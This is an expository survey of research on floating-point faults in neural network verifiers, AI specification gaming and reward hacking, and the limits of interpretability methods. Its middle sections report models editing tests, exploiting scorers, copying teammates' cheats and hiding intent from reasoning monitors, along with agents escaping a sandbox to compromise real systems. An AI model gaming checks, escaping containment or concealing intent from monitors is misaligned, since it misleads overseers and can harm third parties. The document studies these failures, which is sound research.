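Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured the difference between ordinary and hostile conditions. The paper tests a certifier that Murray and two colleagues published in 2025 with a machine-checked proof. The certifier calculates a constant *L* that limits how quickly the network's scores can change as the image changes. It certifies an image if the winning label leads every other label by more than *L* × ε. Because *L* is an overestimate, the check has a safety margin that might have absorbed rounding errors.

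For three normally trained networks, the margin was enough in practice. False certificates existed only for distances of about two millionths or less. A search of the ordinary test images found none at the distances people normally use, such as 0.3 for a network that reads handwritten digits.

Murray then altered the digit network as an attacker might, by adding a million to every value in one layer and subtracting the effect afterward. In real arithmetic the two changes almost exactly cancel. In floating point, the large numbers cause large rounding errors, which remain after the subtraction. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, but the search now found false certificates for 24 of them. In a similarly altered network for small colour photographs, the search refuted 7.9% of the certificates.

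The certifier gives nearly the same answers whether someone trained a network like these herself or downloaded it from a stranger, but she could reasonably ignore rounding only in the first case.

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks with a more drastic hidden fault. Each network contains a sum like the one above, whose result depends on the precision or order of the calculation. The result varies with the computer the network runs on, and it determines whether the network misbehaves. One network was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, running on a graphics processor, was 0.11% accurate when it handled one image at a time and 98.11% accurate when it handled ten. All eight verifiers in the study missed at least two of the five hidden faults, although one of those two never appeared on any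 of the computers tested.

Timing attacks depend on the same kind of deliberate selection. A user's program reads memory millions of times, so the fast and slow reads average out to a fairly steady speed and the user doesn't notice the difference. An attacker picks one read that depends on the secret and repeats it, so averaging removes the unrelated variation instead. In an invented example, a slow read takes 200 cycles longer than a fast one, but other activity varies each measurement by about 2,000 cycles. One measurement is almost useless, but the average of 10,000 varies by only about 20 cycles, which makes the 200-cycle difference obvious.

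### What richer models cost

Researchers know how to bring each of these details into a formal model. They can include leaks in the model of an instruction set, compare pairs of runs, and bound rounding errors. The results are useful, but they can take a lot of effort.

Murray corrects the certifier by calculating a limit *E* on how much rounding can affect the comparison anywhere within the distance ε. An image passes only if the winning label's lead is more than *L* × ε + *E*. The new check rejected every false certificate the searches had found. On five of six networks, the share of test images it certified was only 0.2 to 6.1 percentage points lower than with perfect arithmetic. On the sixth network, for colour photographs, the share fell from 46% to 19%, though measuring some of the errors in advance raised it to 33%.

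The check certifies nothing in 16-bit arithmetic, which is a serious limit because specialised AI hardware often uses 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers. Murray's theorems also assume that the computer rounds in the standard way, and they don't yet cover many of the shortcuts in AI hardware.

Another approach is to verify the code that runs the network, since tools for checking ordinary software already model floating point. Manino and colleagues tried eight such tools on 912 pieces of neural network code. On average, the tools gave the right verdict in 11% of cases, a wrong one in 3%, and none in the rest. They had difficulty with anything larger than a single layer.

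Most specialised neural network verifiers still assume perfect arithmetic, so their answers can conflict with what a computer actually calculates. The field's annual competition has had to decide how to handle these conflicts. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) notes that the same counterexample could give different outputs on different hardware. Earlier rules allowed a small tolerance, so one verifier could prove a property, another could produce a counterexample to it, and both could count as correct.

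*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter rule. A counterexample's input must meet the specification exactly, and a fixed version of one reference program calculates the output. If the output misses the specification by no more than 0.0001, the verifier still gets its points, but its answer doesn't count against a rival that claimed a proof. This makes the contest fair and repeatable. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can't settle the closest cases independently of the software, because the reference program rounds too.

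A richer model also covers only what someone has thought to include. A leakage contract must specify what the attacker can observe, and a contract about timing doesn't protect against someone who measures the processor's power use. Researchers have written a separate contract for power use on one small processor. Programs can now derive contracts automatically, but Reineke notes that the best ones still depend on people to suggest what might leak.

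One team started with a simple contract listing the leaks expected from commercial processors, and extended it each time a test revealed an unexpected one. This process uncovered three vulnerabilities. It resembles counterexample-guided refinement, but in that method the checking program has the whole design. People outside the manufacturer don't have the processor's design, so they can't tell when their list of leaks is complete.

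Engineers can sometimes remove the variation instead of modelling it. If an instruction always takes the same time, a contract needs no entry for that instruction's data. Jia and Rinard suggest networks whose values are all multiples of a fixed step. The step is large enough that the computer can always round an inexact result to the right multiple, so the verifier and the computer would agree exactly. These networks require a special design, though, and in 2020 researchers knew much less about how to train them to be robust than ordinary ones.

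Fixing the order of every calculation would also make results repeatable. *TAO* (2025) reports that existing systems for this are considerably slower and harder to engineer. It instead accepts any result within calculated limits of the expected one, so each computer can keep its fastest method. This can verify that a supplier ran the network it was paid to run, but it can't determine which label is right when two scores differ by less than the limits.

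## Whether more capable AI follows the letter or the intent

The richer models in the previous section help only with details that someone thought to include. People usually manage with incomplete instructions because they can work out what a request is for. A programmer asked to speed up a database knows without being told that it still has to store data. If AI systems filled gaps the same way, an incomplete specification would matter much less.

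Researchers disagree about whether more capable systems will follow the letter of their instructions or the intent. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out that a strong algorithm may find exploits that a weak one misses, which suggests that gaming will get worse. The optimistic view is that older systems gamed their objectives because they didn't understand the task. The boat-racing agent had no concept of a race, but a language model can explain why circling in a lagoon doesn't win one. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 model, lists "substantial improvements in understanding user intent".

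### Misunderstanding and disregard

Both sides could be right, because a system can go against people's intent in two ways. It may fail to work out what they meant, or it may be able to state what they meant and still do something else. A clearer specification should fix the first problem but may not fix the second.

*The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel et al., 2026) gives an example of an AI agent following the letter of a specification. The researchers had AI agents write key-value stores, simple databases that save a value under a key and return it on request. One specification allowed 8 GB of memory. The agent's first workable program used all 8 GB while idle and ran out of memory within 30 seconds of the start of the test. The researchers had assumed that any reasonable program would leave some memory free. After they added this requirement to the specification,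 the same agent left about 15% free.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the second failure. METR, which evaluates AI models, asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program for a graphics processor. o3's program found the answer the scoring software had already worked out, instead of doing the calculation. After o3 produced a plan of this kind, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

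o3's later answer shows that it could recognise the problem, but it may not have recognised it while writing the program. However, OpenAI let METR review samples of o3's written reasoning, and the samples that an automated classifier had flagged discussed the exploits. On some other tasks, o3 consistently answered that its shortcut was what the user wanted, so one model can show both failures.

A more direct test is to state the intention and see whether the behaviour stops. METR added different instructions to one task and ran each version 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and most runs still began with a plan to game the score. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still did so in 14 of 20 runs. METR cautions that the scenario was obviously contrived, and that o3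 may treat such tasks as games in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge.

METR found gaming in 0.7% of o3's runs on one broad set of tasks. Gaming was more than 43 times as common on another set, perhaps because the model could see the whole scoring program in those tasks.

The US standards agency NIST has a definition of cheating on AI tests that doesn't depend on whether the model understood that its solution was unwelcome. That makes sense for correcting test scores, which are equally wrong either way. But anyone who wants to prevent the behaviour needs to know whether the model failed to understand this or understood and went ahead anyway.

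METR judged the cheating it saw in 2025 to be fairly harmless because it was easy to notice. More serious cases followed. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026, agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised systems in real use to try to cheat the evaluation.

### A database that didn't store its values

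Liu and colleagues chose key-value stores partly because their correctness is easy to check. A read must return the last value written under that key. They thought this rule was too simple for an agent to get around. After about 12 iterations without progress, one store became about six times faster. A surprised reviewer read the code and found a random-number generator in the part that reads data.

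The benchmark generated each test value from the key and a small seed, using a fixed formula. The agent's program stored only the 16-byte seed for each key and recalculated the value on every read. Every answer was correct, and the whole workload now fitted in memory. But the program would have been useless for data that no formula produces.

Krentsel and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the project, identify two gaps. The written specification did not require the store to keep the values it receives, a requirement they admit had not occurred to them. The test conditions also differed from real use, where values are arbitrary. In the terms used for the patient monitor, the specification was too weak and an assumption about the world was false.

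The false assumption probably mattered more. The specification already required a read to return the last value written, and a program can do that for arbitrary values only by storing them in some form. Liu and colleagues' remedy is to include hidden random data in the values, which makes recalculation impossible, and to restart the system during testing.

It's unclear from this case alone whether the agent misunderstood or disregarded the intention, since its instructions were to make the store fast and nothing forbade the trick. Whether a shortcut is acceptable also depends on what people want. In another case, the keys in one set of test data were closely packed whole numbers, so the agent used each number directly as a position in memory. That would fail for most real keys, but Liu and colleagues consider it a legitimate optimisation if the owner knows that the keys will always look like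 this.

Agents can also do badly on hidden tests without exploiting anything. *SpecBench* (2026) compares a program's scores on visible and hidden tests. The hidden tests add no new requirements but combine the specified features. In an extreme case, a program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Deliberate exploits were rare. Far more often, an agent had written parts that each passed their own test but didn't work together, such as a database whose features worked only in isolation. A large gap between visible and hidden scores is therefore weak evidence that a model disregards what people want.

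### Tests that contradict the task

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) designed *ImpossibleBench* to separate gaming from ordinary failure. They changed the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written descriptions. For example, a task might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to reject 7. They instructed models to follow the description, so any program that passed every test had to disobey the instructions.

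In the "one-off" version, the researchers changed the expected result of one test. In the "conflicting" version, they kept the original test and added a second that required a different result. The conflicting version gives clearer evidence because no program can pass both tests without cheating. In the one-off version, a model might treat the changed test as a better guide to what the user wants than the description.

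OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks based on large software projects and 54% of the conflicting ones, even though the prompt told it to stop and explain if it found a flawed test. On short, self-contained problems with one altered test, it passed only 2.9%. Some models edited the tests despite being told not to, while others wrote code that treated the tested cases specially.

On the large projects, more capable models generally cheated more, as the pessimistic view predicts. But Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and less capable Claude Sonnet 3.7, so capability wasn't the only influence. Cheating was also harder to detect in complicated work. AI monitors caught 86% to 89% of it on the short problems, but only 42% to 65% on the large projects.

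Models also game tasks that they could complete honestly. *Hungry Hungry Reward Hackers and How We Catch Them* describes a benchmark for speeding up real software, in which GPT-5 classified about 30% of the solutions by recent models as gaming.

### Training to reason

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tests whether training makes models more likely to game a specification. It uses eight settings, five of which don't involve programming. In one, a salesperson's assistant can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, a model has to summarise several articles, but one file is empty, and a simple check will accept an invented summary.

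One study compared four pairs of open models. The second model in each pair was made by training the first with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers after a long chain of reasoning. In every pair, the second model gamed its task more often, by 32% to 170%, so a rate of 10% would have risen to between 13.2% and 27%. The increase averaged 301% in the programming settings and 43% in the others, perhaps because much of the training consisted of programming problems.

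Part of the increase may reflect ability, since some of the untrained models couldn't get far enough in the harder tasks to game them. To separate the effects of training and thinking time, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also varied how long the same model could reason. All six models gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low, but for three the difference was within the margin of error. Thinking for longer therefore seems to matter less than what training rewarded. This supports the pessimists' worry about optimisation, but it also suggests that developers can change the outcome by changing the training.

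### Cheating that spreads among agents

These experiments tested one model at a time. Agents increasingly work in teams, where each can see what the others did and whether it worked. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that it could pass only by breaking an explicit rule. It could instead submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

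When agents based on the model gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the teams' instructions, which told agents that their code would be accepted if it passed the tests they could see. Thirty of 68 single agents cheated when given that sentence, while 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated without it.

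Seeing a successful cheat had an even larger effect. Once the team's shared record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94% of those who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. One example was enough to raise the rate sharply:

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One accepted cheat |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% |

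Rejecting a cheat reduced copying but didn't stop it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record also cheated.

Vaid considers two explanations. The record may act as permission, or it may simply show agents a method that works. The first explains why the same cheat spread much more when its label read "accepted", and why copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance. The second explains why many agents copied even rejected cheats. The results suggest that both played a part.

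If acceptance works as permission, this behaviour doesn't clearly belong to either kind of failure. In inverse reward design, described earlier, an agent treats its stated reward as evidence of what people want. Vaid's agents may have treated acceptance similarly, as evidence that nobody would enforce the written rule. But the acceptance came from an automated check that had no information about what anyone wanted. An agent that learns people's intentions from what its environment rewards can therefore learn the wrong ones.

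Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and none of the work was labelled "accepted". The share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated in 44% of cases, and the rest cheated in 2%. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. All the tasks in the study were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the rates are weak evidence of how often cheating would arise and spread in ordinary use.

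Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception. When it could see a cheat that would be accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so it wasn't honest merely because it missed the chance to cheat. Still, at 95% confidence, this result is compatible with a true cheating rate of up to about 3.5%, or 35 in every 1,000 such cases.

### Why rates fell in 2026

Opus 5.5 is part of a wider change. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, compares that model with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks that are impossible to complete honestly:

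| Task | Model | Gaming rate | With an instruction against gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Programming | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Using a computer | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |

The newer model games less and responds better to the instruction. OpenAI reports a larger change on a test based on an earlier hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The test measures whether a model given a difficult or impossible task exceeds its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time when it ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

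One explanation for falling rates is that models have improved. The Anthropic comparison supports this, because both models faced the same kinds of task. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), gaming also declined over successive versions of a research agent, on a kind of task that wasn't used to select those versions. The experiment doesn't show which changes to the agent caused the decline.

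Another explanation is that people have repaired the tests. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain audited Claude Opus 4.8 on a benchmark of real bugs that programmers had already fixed. In 63% of its successful solutions, the model had looked up the published fix instead of working one out. When Jain's team blocked access to the project's history and restricted the internet, the model's scores fell sharply. If a developer seals a benchmark in this way, the measured rate of gaming will fall even if the model hasn't changed.

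The third explanation is that models recognise tests and behave better during them. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues rarely saw a model mention that it might be in a test. They treat the number of mentions as a minimum, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down, and developers show outsiders little of their models' reasoning. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. It also asked readers to consider its findings on the model's awareness of tests.

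*GPT-6 Astra*, an essay on the model's system card, argues that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor and can keep evidence of misbehaviour out of its written reasoning, so some of its better behaviour may be a warning sign. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* doubts that OpenAI could have fixed serious gaming in the less than two months between the predecessor's release and Astra's. Its argument is speculative because it relies on guesses about how OpenAI trained the models.

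The evidence of real improvement is strongest for Opus 5.5, because an outside researcher tested it on the same problems as models that cheated. But faulty tests in short programming problems have been a well-known trap since *ImpossibleBench*, and a model may have learned to handle that particular trap. Vaid notes that another team found Claude Opus 4.7 copying cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of developers may depend on the setting.

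Models can game specifications less and still misunderstand what users intend. Cognition, which makes a coding agent, finds that models still struggle to infer what users want and to respect unstated constraints. On Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), which tests whether code meets the standards of a real project, the best model scored 45.5% in October. The tasks are also technically hard, so the score doesn't measure understanding alone.

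### What the remedies achieved

Most of the measured remedies change either the instructions or what the agent can do when it gets stuck. This table shows rates of cheating.

| Remedy | Model and setting | Without it | With it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter prompt | GPT-5, short problems | 92% | 1% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Stricter prompt | GPT-5, large projects | 66% | 54% | Zhong and colleagues |
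| Permission to stop and ask for a person | GPT-5, large projects | 54% | 9% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Permission to stop and ask for a person | o3, large projects | 49% | 12% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Warning from an honest agent | Teams of agents | 64% | 21% | Vaid |

On the short problems, the loosest prompt told models to follow the description and pass all the tests, though they couldn't do both. Much of GPT-5's cheating under that prompt may have been a reasonable guess about which instruction mattered more. The strictest prompt removed the ambiguity by telling models to stop and explain any flawed test, but o3 still cheated 33% of the time. METR's appeals not to cheat may have had so little effect because they didn't give o3 an alternative.

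Naming the exact exploit can work better. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues did this, invalid sales fell almost to zero, but gaming in the programming tasks fell much less. The method also requires people to know the exploit in advance, and they usually won't.

**Permission to report an impossible task** greatly reduced cheating by OpenAI's models on large projects, with little loss of performance on ordinary tasks. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also found large reductions for models from OpenAI and xAI, but little or no benefit for the others. In the same study, however, telling models to skip any task they couldn't do cut the rate of invented summaries to below 3% for every model except Grok 4, whose rate fell to 7%.

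A warning from another agent works in a similar way, by pointing out the fault and the rule, but its effect depends on when it comes. After a cheat had been marked as accepted in the record, 82% of Vaid's agents still cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, successful cheating fell almost to zero, but models also solved fewer of the original tasks. Giving models read-only access to the tests restored most of the lost performance and stopped them from cheating by editing the tests. Both measures work by removing opportunities to cheat, so their success doesn't show that a model has become more willing to follow the intent.

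More tests of the same kind may not help. *Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable* (2026) studies models that translate questions into database queries and earn a reward if the query gives the right answer on a sample database. A query can earn the reward by containing the answer instead of looking it up. Making the database larger exposed most queries with accidental mistakes (only 7.8% of a set of deliberately damaged queries still passed), but every query that contained a fixed answer still earned the reward. Catching those queries requires testing them on altered copies of the database in which the right answer is different.

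Liu and colleagues used an AI auditor that regularly reads the agent's code, looks for tricks and adds tests to block them. The agents still wrote stores that beat the best existing system on all 18 specifications, by up to 4.6 times, so blocking the tricks left room for real improvements.

Hubinger (2025) and colleagues at Anthropic and Redwood Research taught a model about exploits, then trained it on real programming tasks from Anthropic that rewarded their use. The model learned to game the tasks, but it also began to cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage. Three remedies worked: preventing the gaming, using more varied safety training, and telling the model during training that gaming was acceptable. A model that has permission to game a task doesn't learn to defy its instructions by gaming it.

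A reward that is harder to game doesn't always produce a better model. In the database study, training with such a reward gave no improvement on the original kind of question, and the improvement on another set was so small that it could be due to chance. This is probably because the new reward gave the model too little information to learn from.

Punishing a model whenever a monitor catches it gaming a task risks teaching it to hide its intent. Vaid describes an experiment in which OpenAI researchers had a monitor read a model's reasoning and made the monitor's verdict part of the reward. Under strong optimisation, the model kept gaming the tasks but stopped revealing in its reasoning that it intended to. METR therefore suggests using monitors to find exploits and then repairing the scoring program, so that the model has less incentive to hide what it does.

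## Whether high-level explanations of neural networks can be trusted

Training can teach a model to keep its intentions out of its written reasoning, so researchers also want to check its internal calculations. A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each producing a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to describe what these activations do in terms people can follow, such as "this part stores the sum of the first two numbers".

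A safety argument can rest on a high-level description of a neural network. For example, an auditor might block a request whenever the part of the network that responds to growing pathogens is active. But the description is an abstraction, so it may omit a detail that matters. Even if a concept is a natural latent, someone has to find where the network represents it and whether the network uses it.

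### Swapping a value between two runs

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the standard test with a network that adds three whole numbers from 0 to 9. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers, stores the result at a certain location, and then adds the third. Researchers test this with an interchange intervention:

1. They run the network on 4, 5, 6 and record the activations at that location. If the hypothesis is right, these represent 9.
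2. They run the network on 1, 2, 3, but replace the activations at that location with the recorded ones.
3. They compare the output with the prediction, which is 9 + 3 = 12 instead of the usual 6.

An output of 12 would not be enough, because a location that held the sum of the last two numbers would also give 1 + 11 = 12. Taking the value from 4, 5, 9 instead separates the two hypotheses, since the first still predicts 12 and the second predicts 15. Geiger and colleagues require the prediction to hold for every pair of inputs, here a million pairs, and a similar test for the third number. If the network passes, the adding procedure is a causal abstraction of it.

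Probing is an older method in which researchers train a small program to predict some quantity from a network's activations. A probe can find information that the network never uses. Swapping activations gives better evidence of use, because a swap changes the output only if later layers respond to the new value.

For larger networks, researchers test a sample of pairs and report the share of swaps that give the predicted output. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) argues that they should also identify the inputs for which an explanation is faithful. An explanation that scores 90% could fail occasionally on requests of all kinds, or it could fail on every request of one kind, which would be worse for an auditor. The paper's method groups inputs whose internal values can replace one another, then trains a classifier to predict which inputs the explanation will hold for.

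### When the map does the work

Networks often spread a quantity over many neurons. Suppose one neuron holds *a* + *b* and another holds *a* − *b*. Neither holds *a*, but half their sum equals *a*. Researchers therefore convert the activations to new coordinates, swap one coordinate, and convert back. They call the conversion an alignment map, and use a computer to search for the map that makes the most swaps succeed.

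*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a network that takes two pairs of objects as input and computes whether both pairs match or both differ. Researchers could not find a set of neurons that held the answer for each pair, but they found both answers after rotating the coordinates.

What if the map can be as complicated as anyone likes? Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that any algorithm then matches any network that meets five conditions:

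- The possible inputs form a list, which may be endless, as sentences do.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- At every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network's layers have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task, so it agrees with the algorithm when nobody intervenes.

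Roughly, the proof works because the activations still identify the input. A complicated enough map can use them to compute the algorithm's output after a swap, then choose activations that make the network produce that output. The map is then doing the calculation it is supposed to find in the network. If a network had memorised the answers to all 1,000 addition problems and met these conditions, it could be mistaken for one that adds the first two numbers first.

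Sutter and colleagues also tried this on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences about two people. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and the text ends "Kristi gave it to", the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm records the order in which the names appear and uses it to choose one. With a small neural network as the map, the algorithm perfectly matched untrained models of every size, whose weights were random. An untrained model has no method for choosing names, so the map must have supplied one.

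One reply is to allow only linear maps, in which each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones. In the same experiment, a linear map came close to a perfect match only once the largest model was fully trained, and the map's score roughly followed how well the model did the task. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* defines implementation so that whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which class of maps is permitted. Linear maps are a plausible choice because later layers can easily read information stored linearly.

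Allowing only linear maps could also hide real structure. Small networks trained to repeat sequences store symbols in a way that no linear map captures, although in 2025 there was no known example in a large pretrained language model. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma in their paper's title. A strict limit on the maps may miss what a network does, while a loose one may attribute to the network something it doesn't do, and they know of no principled way to choose between them.

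Another reply is to test the map on new inputs, since the theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone can learn one that generalises. Sutter and colleagues' maps worked on unseen test sentences, but a map trained with one set of names failed when tested with a completely different set. So new inputs are a useful test if they differ enough from the training inputs. Researchers can also repeat the search on an untrained copy of the network, and distrust any method that succeeds there too.

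### Pathways the network does not normally use

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses a tiny network that copies its input to show why even a linear map can mislead. For an input *x*, the network's three hidden units hold *x*, 0 and *x*. The output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no effect on the output and the second is always zero, so the output comes entirely from the third.

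Suppose researchers run the network on 1 and take a value from a run on 5:

| What they swap | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| The third unit | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| The sum of the first two units | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

In the last row, the sum must rise from 1 to 5, so the swap adds 2 to each of the first two units. The extra 2 in the second unit adds 4 to the output. The swap succeeds even though the network never uses these two units to carry its input. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion because the swap activates a dormant pathway.

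They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, on a task of choosing between two names. Swapping along one direction in a middle layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 47% on average. Swapping the entire layer, which includes that direction, did not reduce the preference at all. When they removed the part of the direction that the network ignores, the effect fell from 47% to 13.5%. For a second direction, in the main channel that carries information between layers, the same removal reduced the effect only from 141% to 128% (anything above 100% reverses the preference). They concluded that the second direction was genuine.

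Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this check also rejects good explanations. In the tiny network, everyone agrees that the third unit carries the signal. But after removing the part of that direction that the output ignores, the swap from 5 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the third unit counts as an illusion too. Wu and colleagues also note that the GPT-2 swap changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything because their own studies often reach far higher scores. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several parts of a network usually contribute to one decision, so a part that accounts for half the preference still matters.

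Wu and colleagues are right about the tiny network, where the label depends on the choice of coordinates, as Makelov and colleagues themselves note. The GPT-2 case is harder to dismiss because swapping the whole layer had no useful effect. Two parts of the layer might carry the signal and normally cancel out, but Makelov and colleagues' results suggest that most such layers would then need such a pair, which they find implausible.

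Activations that a network never produces by itself can be harmless, so their presence is not enough to identify an illusion. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that swapping individual coordinates eventually produces such activations in most settings. The tiny network in the table produces neither 3, 2, 1 nor 1, 0, 5 by itself, so this test cannot distinguish them. Researchers still have to separate harmless cases from misleading ones. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) supplies test cases whose correct classification is known and uses them to score detection methods.

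In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a broader problem that can arise without an unused direction. If one direction in a network separates two kinds of input and an unrelated direction changes the output, a linear map can join the two directions. In a deliberately absurd test, they looked for a feature that makes the verb singular after "man" and plural after "woman". English has no such rule, and the model doesn't follow one. They still found a direction that controlled the verb as the rule predicts, using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation.

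Their second case came from a benchmark, which had proposed that a language model adding two-digit numbers might store whether to carry a one. If so, replacing the stored value during 27 + 64 with the one from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. The slightly more flexible map made such swaps work in Llama 3.1 8B. But when the researchers deleted the two dimensions found with the map, the model's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The model can apparently add without them, though networks can sometimes compensate for a deleted part.

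A successful swap therefore shows that a direction can control the output, and deleting the direction helps to show whether the network relies on it. For genuine subject-verb agreement, the direction that separated the inputs lined up with the one that changed the output, but in the two misleading cases these directions were at right angles.

### What sparse autoencoders leave out

Interchange interventions test an existing hypothesis. To find hypotheses, researchers often use sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Each feature gets a label summarising the inputs that activate it. The sum only approximates the activations, so any explanation in terms of features leaves out the difference.

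*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels et al., 2024) examines the error, the part of a model's activations that a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct. A linear formula could predict about half of the error from the original activations, and more than 90% of its size. The unpredictable part seems to contain fewer undiscovered features, so a larger dictionary may not remove it. This part also accounts for a proportional share of the drop in the model's performance when researchers replace the real activations with the autoencoder's version.

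The size of an autoencoder's error does not show what information is missing. Suppose a layer stores a request's topic and its urgency. One autoencoder could lose detail about the topic and another about the urgency, with the same average error, but only the second would help detect dangerous topics. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore adds a term to the training objective that protects the information needed for particular tasks, though someone still has to choose those tasks.

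An autoencoder can also reconstruct activations perfectly without finding the right features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) considers activations that vary along a single direction, say north and south. One autoencoder can represent "north" as north-east plus north-west, whose sideways parts cancel. Another can tilt its two features up and down instead of sideways. The paper proves that infinitely many autoencoders reconstruct such activations exactly, and that two of them can have almost unrelated features. Experiments that delete features can also mislead, because deleting one feature of a pair leaves a sideways part that was never in the original activations.

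The features can also change even when the input's meaning barely changes. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) gives the example of a request about culturing a pathogen. After a word was replaced with a synonym, the strongest features were about workplace culture, so an auditor who relied on them would have let the request through.

They searched for disruptive paraphrases in five open model families, using sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which imitate a step in the network's calculation. After a one-word change, the average overlap between the old and new lists of the 20 strongest features corresponded to about 11 to 18 shared features. After a paraphrase of the whole sentence, it was about 5 to 14. Some of this instability comes from the models, since GPT-2's prediction of the next word changed after 21% of the one-word changes.

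Ladner and Althoff used neural network verifiers to bound the difference between the autoencoder and the model over a whole region of similar inputs. The difference grew in later layers, enough that they doubt the features there mean much. Retraining one GPT-2 autoencoder with the verifier cut the guaranteed bound by about 90%. Even then, they could prove for only two or three of the 20 strongest features that the feature would persist under every change in the region.

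### Explanations that shorten a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes a different test, which is to use the explanation to prove that a network reaches a certain accuracy. Running the network on every possible input would also prove this, without any understanding of the network, but the proof would be enormous. A good explanation should allow a much shorter proof that guarantees nearly the same accuracy.

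The researchers trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, which allows about 17 million inputs. The explanation is that the network pays about 3.4 times as much attention to each number as to the next smaller one, then copies the number that gets the most attention. The table gives averages for four of their 102 proof strategies.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
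|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Split the network into three parts and check combinations of up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of combining the parts | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points. It works because Gross and colleagues showed that a network of this kind must answer correctly on a full list if it answers correctly on certain simple inputs built from that list's numbers.

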